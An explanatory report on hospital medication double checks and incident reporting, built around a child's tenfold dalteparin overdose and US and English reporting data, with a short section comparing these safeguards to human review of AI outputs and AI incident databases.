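# Hospital incident reporting and independent double checks: the evidence and its lessons for AI oversight

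## Medication errors, incident reports and double checks in hospitals

In a hospital, a doctor prescribes a medicine, a pharmacy dispenses it, a nurse prepares it and gives it to the patient, and staff then watch for its effects. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, and hospitals have relied on two safeguards against them for decades. For some medicines, a second person checks the dose before the patient receives it. When something still goes wrong, staff file a report so that the hospital can learn from it. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) now uses similar safeguards, with people approving what AI systems produce or propose to do and databases collecting accounts of AI failures. Researchers have measured how well the hospital safeguards work.

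### One dose, from prescription to bedside

In March 2020 Felicity, a four-year-old heart patient in an English hospital, developed a blood clot in her leg. She had recently bled into her brain, so her doctors had to thin her blood with care. They agreed by email on dalteparin, an injected blood thinner, at 100 units per kilogram of body weight twice a day. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes in detail what followed. HSIB was a national body that investigated incidents without seeking to blame anyone.

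A junior doctor looked up the dose in the British National Formulary for Children, the standard reference, and calculated 15.2 kg × 100 units/kg = 1,520 units, which he rounded down to 1,500. He then opened the electronic prescribing system, which had run on the hospital's adult wards for eight years and on this ward for ten months. The only ready-made dalteparin list he could see was the adult one. He picked a pre-filled syringe of 15,000 units, and the software copied 15,000 into the dose field. He meant to change this to 1,500 but did not. The system's dose calculator needed a weight, which nobody had entered, and the hospital seems to have set no alert for dalteparin overdoses. In a comment box he typed "as per discussion with haematology", as he often did, because nurses tended to query doses when no doctor was around.

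A pharmacist then reviewed the prescription for safety. This was a *single check*, in which one person verifies the work before it goes ahead. She would normally have done it on the ward and calculated the dose by hand, but that Friday she was short of time and did it from a noisy office. She thought the dose was high, checked the formulary, noticed a "15", saw the comment about haematology and approved the prescription. Pharmacy staff printed a worksheet, made a label, collected the syringes and checked the product, label and expiry date. That final check is meant to catch a different kind of mistake, such as the wrong box or label, and here the syringes matched the worksheet. Before the electronic system was introduced, worksheets were pink for children and yellow for adults, but now they were all white.

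Nurses on the ward usually draw a child's dose of dalteparin from a vial and dilute it, and they can make measuring or arithmetic mistakes when they do. This syringe came ready to use, with an instruction to give all of it. Shortly after seven that evening, Nurse 1 (HSIB's label) asked Nurse 2 for a second check. Nurse 2 questioned the size of the dose. Nurse 1 answered that pharmacy had discussed it, and Nurse 2 saw the comment about haematology on the screen. Felicity then received ten times the dose her doctors intended.

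The two nurses did a *primed double check*, a second check made after the first person has shared information that may influence it. Priming can be much slighter than this. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports a survey in which a medication safety officer gave the example of a nurse who asks a colleague "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?". In an *independent double check*, two people verify separately and compare results only after both have finished. Had the nurses done this, each would have started from Felicity's weight and the formulary, arrived alone at about 1,500 units, and only then looked at the other's figure.

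No pair of nurses did that over the weekend, and four more overdoses followed. One second checker remarked on the "whacking" dose. At least two pairs consulted the formulary and saw that the dose was out of range. But sick children on this ward sometimes received doses outside the published range, and the nurses believed that doctors, pharmacy and haematology had all approved this one. HSIB's human factors adviser counted seven successive checks before anyone identified the error. The adviser did not regard them as independent, because everyone had encountered the same reassuring comment and worked from the same prescribing screen.

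While preparing dalteparin for a different child on Sunday night, Nurse 8 noticed that Felicity's box had a purple band, whereas the ward's usual boxes had orange ones. A few hours later Felicity vomited blood. Nurse 8 thought about the box during her break, checked the dose against the formulary, found the mistake and raised the alarm. She was already suspicious when she read the comment about haematology, and the adviser thought this was probably why it did not influence her.

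Independence alone might not have been enough. HSIB distinguishes checking that a syringe matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription is right for the patient. Two nurses in separate rooms, each comparing the syringe with the screen, would both have found that they matched. To catch the error, at least one nurse had to check a source other than the screen and trust it over the screen. Hospital rules are often vague about these points. Halligan and colleagues read the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. About 78% required a double check for all medicines given to children, and 63% said that double checks must be independent, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do one or why independence matters. A second signature therefore proves little, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*,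 warn against treating a documented check as an independent one.

### Errors, harm and reports

A *medication administration error* is a difference between what the prescriber ordered and what the patient received. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, the plan for a study of cutting back double checks in English hospitals. By this definition, the five overdoses resulted from a prescribing error, not administration errors, because the nurses gave what the screen showed. The clearest administration error of the weekend was much less serious. Saturday's evening dose, due at 18:00, was given at 22:00.

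A *harm event* is an injury or other bad outcome that comes from care and not from the patient's illness. On Monday a scan showed a new bleed in Felicity's brain, and HSIB concluded that the overdose had contributed to it. Because she had bled there before, it took some judgement to separate the effects of care from those of her illness. A harm event can also occur without an error. Doctors gave Felicity a drug to reverse the blood thinning, and she had an allergic reaction to it. This was also harm from care, though HSIB describes no mistake in the decision to give the drug. In the United States, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a summary of work by the health department's inspector general, reports that 25% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm during their stays in October 2018, and that better care could have prevented 43% of those harm events. Medicare is the public insurance scheme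 that mainly covers older people.

A *near miss* is an error or failure that could have caused harm but did not. Felicity's sixth dose, taken by itself, was a near miss because a doctor told the nurses to withhold it when the syringe was already on the ward and the prescription was still active. An *incident report* is a record, usually filed by staff, of a harm event, an error or a near miss. Staff reported the overdose after Nurse 8's discovery, and the hospital entered it in a national database of serious incidents and notified HSIB.

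### How often medicines go wrong

The most familiar British error rates come from McLeod, Barber and Franklin (2013), in *Methodological variations and their effects on reported medication administration error rates*. They pooled studies in which researchers watched staff give medicines. Among adults, errors occurred in 5.6% of 21,533 non-intravenous doses and 35% of 154 intravenous doses. Fylan and colleagues still used both figures in 2026, describing the lower one as the rate for oral medicines. A higher rate for intravenous drugs is plausible because a nurse may have to mix them, dilute them and set the speed at which they run. But 154 doses is a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the intravenous rate runs from 2% to 68%.

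Newer reviews still report widely varying error rates. Rajakumar, Rajah and colleagues (2025), in *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, found intravenous error rates from 5.0% to 62.9% across 23 studies. The 2026 meta-analysis *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* gives a pooled administration error rate of 32%, with regional estimates from 3% to 71%.

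Much of the variation in reported error rates comes from what researchers count as an error. In one study that McLeod and colleagues examined, including doses given more than half an hour off schedule raised the intravenous error rate from 27% to 69%. A study using that rule would have counted Felicity's Saturday dose as an error because it was late, but would have missed the tenfold overdose in the syringe. An older international review, *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, excluded timing errors and found a median error rate of 10.5%. A fair working estimate is probably 5% to 10% of doses for ordinary medicines, and considerably more for intravenous ones.

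The standard estimate for England is 237 million medication errors a year across hospitals, general practice and care homes. It comes from Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden of medication error*. Hospitals account for 47.3 million, of which 37.1 million occur at administration. These figures were calculated rather than counted. For hospital administration, about 114,000 occupied beds were multiplied by 4.78 medicines per patient and 365 days to give roughly 200 million doses a year, then by 18.6%, the average error rate in five British studies. The calculation assumes that each patient takes each medicine once a day, which is plainly too low (Felicity's dalteparin was twice daily). Other assumptions raise the national total to as much as 590 million. The activity data are from 2015–16, and the total includes errors caught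 before they reached a patient.

Elliott and colleagues judged that 72% of these errors had little or no potential for harm. Hospital prescribing produces about 4 million errors a year, a ninth as many as administration, but about 293,000 of them could cause severe harm, compared with about 101,000 of the administration errors. The severity figures for administration come from a single study of elderly psychiatric patients, so the comparison is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a bedside check that only compares the syringe with the prescription is aimed at the more common errors and misses many of those that could cause severe harm.

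Estimates of deaths vary even more. Elliott and colleagues' main estimate is that medication errors cause or contribute to 1,708 deaths a year, counting only definitely avoidable harm. Their highest estimate, which also counts possibly avoidable harm and covers a wider range of health services, is 22,303. Fylan and colleagues cite a figure of about 12,000 from another analysis.

### Before harm and after it

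A double check can catch an error before the patient receives the dose, but it takes a second person's time on every dose it covers, whether or not anything is wrong. An incident report normally comes too late to help the patient it describes. It can help later patients, but only if somebody reads it, works out the cause and changes something.

Reporting can reach causes that bedside checking cannot. Two nurses checking a dose could not have removed the adult default from the prescribing screen. After the overdose, the hospital invited the junior doctor to help develop the children's section of its next prescribing system, and HSIB recommended that the medicines regulator guide manufacturers of such systems on their legal obligations. Staff can also report a fault before it hurts anyone. Felicity's ward had a paper log for problems with the prescribing software, but the team could not recall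 any improvement that came of it, and HSIB heard that such problems did not always reach the hospital's incident reporting system. Missing reports are a general weakness. HHS OIG found that hospitals failed to capture half of the harm events among Medicare patients.

Incident reports also lead hospitals to add checks. Halligan and colleagues believe that many English hospitals adopted double checking over the past 25 to 30 years because investigations of errors recommended it. They suspect that the lists of medicines needing a check grew the same way. After a nurse makes a mistake with intravenous fluid, for example, the hospital adds intravenous fluids to the list. This response is understandable, but it lets a hospital add checks without finding out whether they catch errors, and ward studies so far provide only weak evidence for them.

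### The counterparts in AI

In AI, the equivalent of checking a dose is a *review gate*, a point at which an AI output or action waits for approval before it takes effect. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, proposes a command, and a programmer reads and approves it before it runs. The agent does the first nurse's work and the programmer is the second checker. If the agent's explanation appears beside the command, it primes the programmer, much as the comment about haematology primed Felicity's nurses. The comparison is weaker when the output is hard to verify. A programmer can sometimes run a test, but someone reviewing a long summary or a business plan may have no reference like the formulary's 100 units per kilogram. An AI system can also produce work far faster than a person can read it, unlike a nurse drawing up syringes.

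The AI equivalent of hospital reporting is an *incident database*, an organised collection of incident reports from many sources, which might include developers, users, journalists or researchers. A report might concern a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or an agent that deleted the wrong files. The biggest difference from hospitals is in the records available afterwards. A hospital keeps a chart for every patient, so an outside reviewer can go back through the charts and find harm that nobody reported. There is no such chart for each person an AI system affects, and the closest substitute is usually the system's logs. The company that runs the system usually holds these logs, and they may not show what happened to the user afterwards.

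Some hospital findings about how people check and report are more likely to apply to AI than others. Nurse 2 was willing to accept that the experts had already looked at the dose. That does not seem unique to nursing, and a programmer or a bank clerk might do the same with an AI system's recommendation. A finding about how many nurses a ward needs on a Saturday night is much less likely to apply. Most of the hospital evidence falls between these two examples, and its relevance to AI depends on why a safeguard failed as well as how often.

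## What happens to a hospital incident report

Before an incident report can help later patients, someone has to notice that a patient was harmed, recognise the harm as reportable, and file the report. The hospital then has to sort it, investigate it, change something, tell its staff and sometimes notify an outside body. Felicity's overdose got through most of these stages, but only after a nurse wondered about the colour of a box. Many harm events are never noticed, or are noticed but not recognised as reportable.

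A hospital cannot tell from its own reports how many events its staff failed to report. Measuring the *capture rate*, the share of events that the reporting system recorded, requires a separate count of what happened. The most useful counts come from the inspector general of the US health department, whose staff have twice searched patients' charts for harm and then asked the hospitals what they knew about it.

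### Searching the charts for harm

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) uses a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events in these patients' medical records. Their broad definition of harm, quoted in BenefitsPRO (2025), includes unpreventable harm and failures to give needed care.

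HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) explains how such a review works, using an earlier sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. A case passed the first stage if the billing data showed a diagnosis that was absent on admission, a nurse found signs of possible harm in the record, or the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the records of the 420 cases that passed and identified 302 harm events, of which 128 were serious and 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage.

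The investigators told each hospital which patient had come to harm, during which stay and how. They asked whether an incident reporting system had captured the event and requested supporting documents. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

In 2023, 154 hospitals answered a survey about 266 of the 299 events among the 2018 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems did not capture 49% of these events, and investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that the hospitals had definitely captured.

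### Comparing the 2012 and 2025 figures

| | HHS OIG, 2012 | HHS OIG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events found in charts | 302 | 299 |
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
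| Unclear | No such category | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The share of harm events that hospitals missed fell from 86% to 49%, which the inspector general's office takes as a sign of improvement. The fall is less impressive than it looks because hospitals confirmed capturing only 35% of events, and their answers on the remaining 16% were unclear. The survey came about five years after the events, which may explain the unclear answers.

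The larger difficulty is that the two studies counted different things. The 2012 study counted events captured by incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs. The 2025 study also counted events that hospitals had found by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. Fierce Healthcare reports that these were the two most common routes, with record review flagging 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring 40%. If incident reports flagged less than 40% of the captured events, they accounted for fewer than 38 of all 266 events, or at most about 14%.

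That is no better than in 2012. The calculation is rough, because a nurse who finds harm in a chart may file an incident report, and the earlier study would have counted that report. Still, the two studies give little reason to think that staff report more than they used to. More likely, hospitals have become better at looking for harm in other ways.

### Four ways to find harm

Voluntary reporting is cheap and hospitals already have it, but it finds the fewest harm events. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports found about 4% as many harm events as a search of charts. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* gives a range of 2% to 8%. The inspector general's 14% is high by comparison, perhaps because it included the specialised logs.

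Record review usually relies on a list of *triggers*, clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion that suggest a reviewer should look more closely at a chart. In Felicity's case, a reviewer would probably have noticed the drug that doctors gave to reverse the blood thinning, and found the overdose from there. Record review takes time, and the number of harm events it finds depends on the list. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* compared two versions of a review tool on two similar groups of 100 patients. One version took a median of 19 minutes per file and found one harm event, while the other took 29 minutes and found 30 events.

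Established methods give more consistent results than that, but the results still differ. The Estonian study cites agreement between reviewers of 83% to 94% for the best-known trigger list, the Global Trigger Tool. The average score was 0.65 after correcting for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes a Swedish test in which two teams applied different methods to the same 350 orthopaedic admissions. Together they found 160 harm events in 105 of the records, and physicians had to re-review events that only one method had found. A capture rate of 14% or 35% is therefore a share of the harm that reviewers found. If they missed some harm that the hospital also missed, the true rate is lower.

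Direct observation of staff, the method behind the pooled error rates for giving medicines, can pick up harmless mistakes that nobody on the ward noticed. But it is expensive, and observers see only what happens while they are there. They can also miss a wrong dose if it matches the prescription, as Felicity's did.

Automated alerts apply triggers by computer while the patient is still in hospital, so staff may be able to limit the harm. They depend on what is in the electronic record, and Felicity's lacked her weight. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a review of medication harm, reports that computerised methods and direct surveillance find up to eight times as many events as voluntary reporting. In the review, direct surveillance usually means live chart review or interviews with patients, which is broader than watching a nurse give a dose.

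The inspector general's studies compared methods on the same patients, but only by starting from harm in the charts and looking for matching reports. They did not check how many reported events the chart reviewers had missed. Some reports would probably have had no match, because a near miss or a confusing prescribing screen may leave no trace in a patient's chart. Reports also contain an account from someone who was there. In 2012 HHS OIG interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured an event, and what they valued most about reports was that staff could describe the circumstances and what might have contributed. So a hospital that replaced reporting with automated alerts would probably count more harm but understand some of it less well.

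### Noticing, recognising and filing

Of the 40 events in the 2012 study that reached a reporting system, nurses noticed 24 during ordinary care and found the other 16 through deliberate checks, such as skin assessments for pressure ulcers. Harm that looks like illness is harder to notice. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that hospitals in the 2025 study said 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and another 4% were discovered after the patient had gone home.

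Staff also leave some events unreported because they do not regard them as reportable. Hospitals said that staff saw 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects of treatment rather than as harm. For another 16% (18% in Fierce Healthcare's account), it was not standard practice to record that kind of event. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that several hospitals required a record only for serious injury or death. It also reports that teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care.

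Administrators gave a similar explanation in 2012. They thought staff had probably not seen 62% of all harm events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the event was an expected side effect. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, as hospitals train them to do, but only 1 of 17 events linked to catheters, such as infections. None of the 34 hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report. In both studies, hospitals gave these explanations years after the events, so the 46% is better evidence of how hospitals define harm than of what a particular nurse was thinking.

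Hospitals have a reasonable argument for leaving some harm out. Reporting every expected side effect would overwhelm a ward's safety staff with paperwork, and the inspector general estimated that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm events. But "known complication" is a poor reason not to record something, because it often takes an investigation to find out whether the complication was avoidable. Bleeding is a known complication of blood thinners, but Felicity bled after receiving ten times the intended dose. The unreported events in the 2012 study included four fatal bleeds in patients who had received blood thinners. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The 2025 study again found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

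Some events go unreported even though staff know they should report them. In 2012 these made up 25% of all harm events, and reporting them would have raised the capture rate from 14% to 38%. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would report the event. In the 2025 study, hospitals said their systems should have captured 8% of the missed events. Fear of punishment also deters some reports, but the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, believes a far more common reason is that staff don't recognise harm as reportable.

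Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, although most systems were open to any member of staff. Woodward (2026) argues in *Myths related to incident reporting* that reports therefore mainly reflect what one profession sees and what is easy to report, and that hospitals and national bodies then use them to set priorities. The administrators had a similar worry that a hospital guided by its reports might spend too much on preventing falls and too little on preventing blood clots. A fall happens at a particular moment and somebody usually sees it, whereas a clot develops over days.

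### From report to investigation

Even a filed report may not reach anyone who can act on it. In the 2012 study, 29 of the 40 reports went into general systems that safety staff reviewed at least daily. The other 11 went into departmental systems, and the central safety team usually learned of them only from periodic summaries. At one hospital, a nurse entered a pressure ulcer in a wound log, and the safety team did not see it until the end of the month.

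Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events, some through informal conversations soon afterwards and others through structured analyses. They did not investigate the other 12 because they thought these were isolated incidents unlikely to recur. That judgement is risky when staff report so few events. If they report one event in seven, something that has happened seven times may look like a one-off.

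Only five of the 40 reports led to a change in policy or practice. The lack of a change is not always a failure, because some patients will develop pressure ulcers, for example, even if the hospital already takes good precautions. Three of the five changes followed a review of several similar events, so a report that seems useless by itself may become useful once similar ones arrive.

In the 2025 study, the investigators had enough information to follow up only 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. TechTarget gives the figure as 17 out of 94, which treats the events with missing information as though nobody had investigated them. A narrow view of harm can keep hospitals from investigating events as well as from capturing them. Hospitals gave much the same reasons for both: they believed that the harm was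 not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that it was an expected risk of treatment.

### Root cause analysis and the choice of remedy

A *root cause analysis* is a structured investigation of the conditions that led to an incident, beyond the actions of the people involved. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* quotes a similar definition from England's former national rules. A quick review of Felicity's case might have concluded only that the two nurses who gave the first dose should have checked it more carefully. A root cause analysis would also examine the comment about haematology, the missing weight and the adult default.

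Finding these causes does not guarantee a good remedy. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* grades recommendations with a scale adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Training and education rank as weak because they depend on people changing their behaviour. Changes to policies and guidelines rank as medium, as does a standard form for passing on information. Strong remedies change the equipment or software so that safety depends less on what people do. One example in the study is an electronic record that prevents staff from altering the criteria for an emergency call without a senior doctor's authorisation.

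After Felicity's overdose, an email reminding nurses to consult the formulary would have been a weak remedy. A new policy on how pharmacists review children's prescriptions would have been stronger, and a prescribing screen that blocked a child's order until somebody entered a weight would have been stronger still. *From safety science to operational reality*, which applies a similar ranking to HSIB's investigations, links the strength of a remedy to how little it relies on staff continuing to comply. A double check is not a strong remedy by that test, because two people have to do it properly every time.

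Hospitals often choose weak remedies. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposals and actions in a large set of reports were weak or vague, or did not specify what anyone should do. The improvements listed in HHS OIG's 2025 study include staff training and closer monitoring for similar events. The analysis behind a remedy can also be vague. *Our first review*, a study of root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals, rejected one system for classifying causes partly because some reports described the causes too loosely to fit it.

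There are practical reasons for this. A ward manager can send a reminder the same afternoon, but changing prescribing software may take money, a supplier's cooperation and months of testing. Weak remedies can still be useful, since the scale ranks remedies by how well they are likely to work, not how well they did. There is little evidence on how well they did. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 articles on local investigations, includes one in which managers rated the effects of 277 completed actions. They judged that 84% had made things better or much better and none had made them worse. But these were local managers rating local actions, and none of the 11 articles gave comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. One reported that similar incidents kept happening despite several investigations.

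### Who hears about it

US rules require hospitals that treat Medicare patients to share what they learn from errors throughout the hospital. Staff who hear nothing back may conclude that reporting is pointless, which is one reason they stop, according to the Betsy Lehman Center. TechTarget reports that hospitals in the 2025 study told patients of only about a third of the harm events.

Hospitals report even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo to the main study, examines external reporting of the 94 captured events. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national tracking system and can cut payments to those that do not routinely do so. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required reports of some kinds of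 harm, mostly the most serious. At least one of these requirements applied to 15 of the 94 events, and hospitals had reported five.

Hospitals reported four of the nine events that CMS required them to report and one of the eight that states required (two events fell under both). Two of the seven events that hospitals did not report to states contributed to patients' deaths. One of these patients had dying intestinal tissue and waited five days for surgery. When the investigators asked, the hospital could not confirm whether anyone had reported the event. Some hospitals misread the reporting criteria. One did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. Fifteen events are too few to estimate a reliable national rate, but hospitals already had records of all of them.

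In an earlier memo, from 2012, HHS OIG found that about 12% of all harm events met state reporting requirements and hospitals reported 1%. It concluded that events went unreported mostly because hospitals had not identified them. The 2025 memo shows that hospitals can also fail to report events they have identified. Narrow criteria keep further harm out of official statistics, even when everyone follows the rules. *Only 13% of hospital-onset sepsis meets HAI reporting criteria* (Taylor, 2026) describes a study of patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital. Only 13% of cases met the criteria for reporting a hospital infection.

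The US also has patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals, look for patterns and send back advice. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme has fallen short as a means of national learning. Hospital inspections do not make up for this. In 2012 the bodies that accredit hospitals said they would not examine how a hospital collects its reports unless they had already found signs of a problem. The 2025 study recommended that CMS make sure inspectors prioritise the rule that hospitals track and act on harm. HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025, although CMS had not carried it out. It still lists another recommendation, for a shared national definition of harm events, as open.

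### England's new system

England set up a voluntary national reporting scheme, the National Reporting and Learning System, in 2003. A 2025 review of the years that followed, *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, describes a complex and fragmented set of systems for reporting, investigation and oversight, and cites criticism of slow progress on safety.

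From 2010 a national policy, the Serious Incident Framework, set out which incidents hospitals should investigate and how. *Closing investigations* notes that its definition of a serious incident was almost two pages long and focused on harmful outcomes, such as unexpected or avoidable deaths and injuries. Felicity's brain bleed fitted that definition well. Her sixth dose, which a doctor stopped in time, would have fitted it poorly on its own, although the faults behind it were the same.

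The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced this policy. It was introduced in August 2022, and hospital trusts had to follow it from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). It moves away from root cause analysis towards studying how the parts of a system work together, and it covers near misses as well as harm. Root cause analysis was also supposed to look beyond individuals, so moving away from it was partly an admission that investigations under the old policy often did not. Reports now go to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, and *Patient safety in dentistry* explains that hospitals' local reporting software feeds into it. Dental and general practices may adopt the new framework but do not have to.

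It is not yet clear whether patients are safer as a result. Two recent studies of systems-based investigation, *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025) and *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026), examine how staff in mental health services respond to incidents or write up their investigations. According to the 2026 study, researchers have done little to test whether such investigations lead to improvements that reduce harm. The number of reports reaching the national service cannot settle the question, because a rise may mean that more is going wrong or that staff have become better at reporting it, as ten of the American administrators said of their own systems in 2012.

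## Blame, legal protection and the willingness to report

Some incidents go unreported because the people who know about them fear the consequences. A nurse who reports her own mistake gives her employer a written account of it, which a licensing board, a prosecutor or the patient's lawyer may also seek. Aviation tackled this problem in the 1970s by protecting people who report, and several legislatures have since tried to do the same for healthcare. The protections vary widely in what they cover, and there is less evidence that they work than one might expect.

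### Four kinds of protection

When a report is *anonymous*, nobody knows who filed it, not even the people who run the reporting system, so investigators cannot ask the reporter follow-up questions. Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005), in *The Danish patient safety experience*, advise against anonymous reports for this reason. Danish hospital staff may report anonymously, but most give their names.

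With *confidentiality*, the people who receive the report know who filed it but may not pass the name on. How much this reassures staff depends on who those people are. A nurse may trust a safety analyst in another city more than a manager on her own ward.

*Immunity* is protection from punishment, and it can be narrow or broad. Narrow immunity stops employers or regulators from punishing someone for filing a report or for what it contains. Broad immunity waives the penalty for the mistake itself, even if the authorities learn about it some other way. A nurse with only narrow immunity can still lose her job over an overdose if the patient's family complains.

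When *legal privilege* covers an incident report, a court cannot order the hospital to hand it over, and lawyers cannot use it as evidence. Lawyers can still try to prove the same facts from the patient's chart or by questioning witnesses.

Kentucky has recently strengthened one of these protections and limited another. In March 2024 it became the first US state to shield healthcare workers from criminal prosecution for unintentional errors, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024). The following year the Kentucky Supreme Court (2025) ruled in a lawsuit over a patient's fall that the hospital could withhold its root cause analysis but had to hand over the incident report, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's summary, *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis*.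 The report was not protected because staff had written it at the time of the fall to meet state reporting rules, so a nurse's report of an honest mistake may still be disclosed in a civil suit.

### Just culture

A *just culture* policy does not punish honest mistakes but holds people to account for reckless acts. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) distinguishes errors, risky decisions and recklessness. A slip is an error in which someone means to do the right thing and does something else. The usual advice is to console the person and fix whatever made the slip easy. A risky decision can be a habitual shortcut that someone takes without seeing the danger, often because colleagues take it too and nothing has gone wrong. The usual response is to coach the person and ask why the shortcut was attractive. The policy calls for punishment only when someone is reckless, which means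 they know that a risk is serious and unjustified and take it anyway.

The junior doctor made a slip by meaning to change Felicity's dose from 15,000 units to 1,500 but not doing so. Because she was short of time, the pharmacist took a shortcut and approved the dose from a noisy office without working it out by hand. It would have been reckless for a nurse to realise that the dose was ten times too high and give it anyway to avoid an argument, but HSIB did not describe anyone doing this.

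Risky habits and recklessness are hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on what the person knew. Managers have to infer that afterwards, usually when they already know the patient came to harm. One common test is whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same thing. The answer is unusually clear for Felicity's nurses, since several pairs of them did the same. Managers may also be judging a shortcut that their own staffing decisions encouraged.

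A nurse has to decide whether to report before anyone has classified what she did. She may not want to risk reporting, even if the policy would treat her fairly. Paradiso writes that nurses already feared individual blame for their hospitals' failings before the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, the best-known of recent years.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

After an airline crash in 1974, investigators found that people in US aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports* by the pilots' association AOPA. The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, started a voluntary reporting programme. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has received the reports ever since through the Aviation Safety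 Reporting System.

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form with a strip carrying their name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to ask questions. The staff then stamp the strip with the time, return it without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The report is confidential until then and anonymous afterwards, so investigators can follow it up without leaving a lasting record of names. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

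The stamped strip has a second use. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary skill or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
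- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

This is a *safe harbour*, a rule that limits legal penalties for those who report promptly and honestly. AOPA says that pilots often file reports to qualify for it. That increases the number of reports, but probably skews them towards violations that pilots expect the FAA to notice. Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* whether immunity was the system's vital provision. The number of reports cannot answer that question, because pilots get confidentiality and the penalty waiver together.

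This system is hard to copy in hospitals mainly because it excludes accidents. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached. Other bodies investigate aircraft accidents, which are hard to miss. Hospitals want reports of harm as well as near misses, and much harm is easy to overlook. A hospital version of the aviation rule would protect the report of Felicity's sixth dose, which a doctor stopped, but probably not a report of the overdoses that contributed to her brain bleed.

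### Privileged documents in the United States

The US *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* mainly protects documents, namely the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it. With a few exceptions, nobody can obtain these documents for a lawsuit, criminal case or disciplinary hearing, or use them as evidence in one. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a patient, reporter or healthcare provider faces a penalty of up to $10,000 each time.

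The Act also forbids hospitals to dismiss staff, or deny them promotion, for making such a report in good faith. Staff can sue to recover their jobs and lost pay. But the Act offers no immunity for the mistake itself, so a hospital may dismiss a nurse for giving the wrong drug, but not for reporting it. In practice, the hospital's reason may be hard to prove.

Medical records, bills and other original records are not privileged, even if the hospital sends copies to a patient safety organisation. Congress also allowed judges in criminal cases to examine privileged material in private and release it if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

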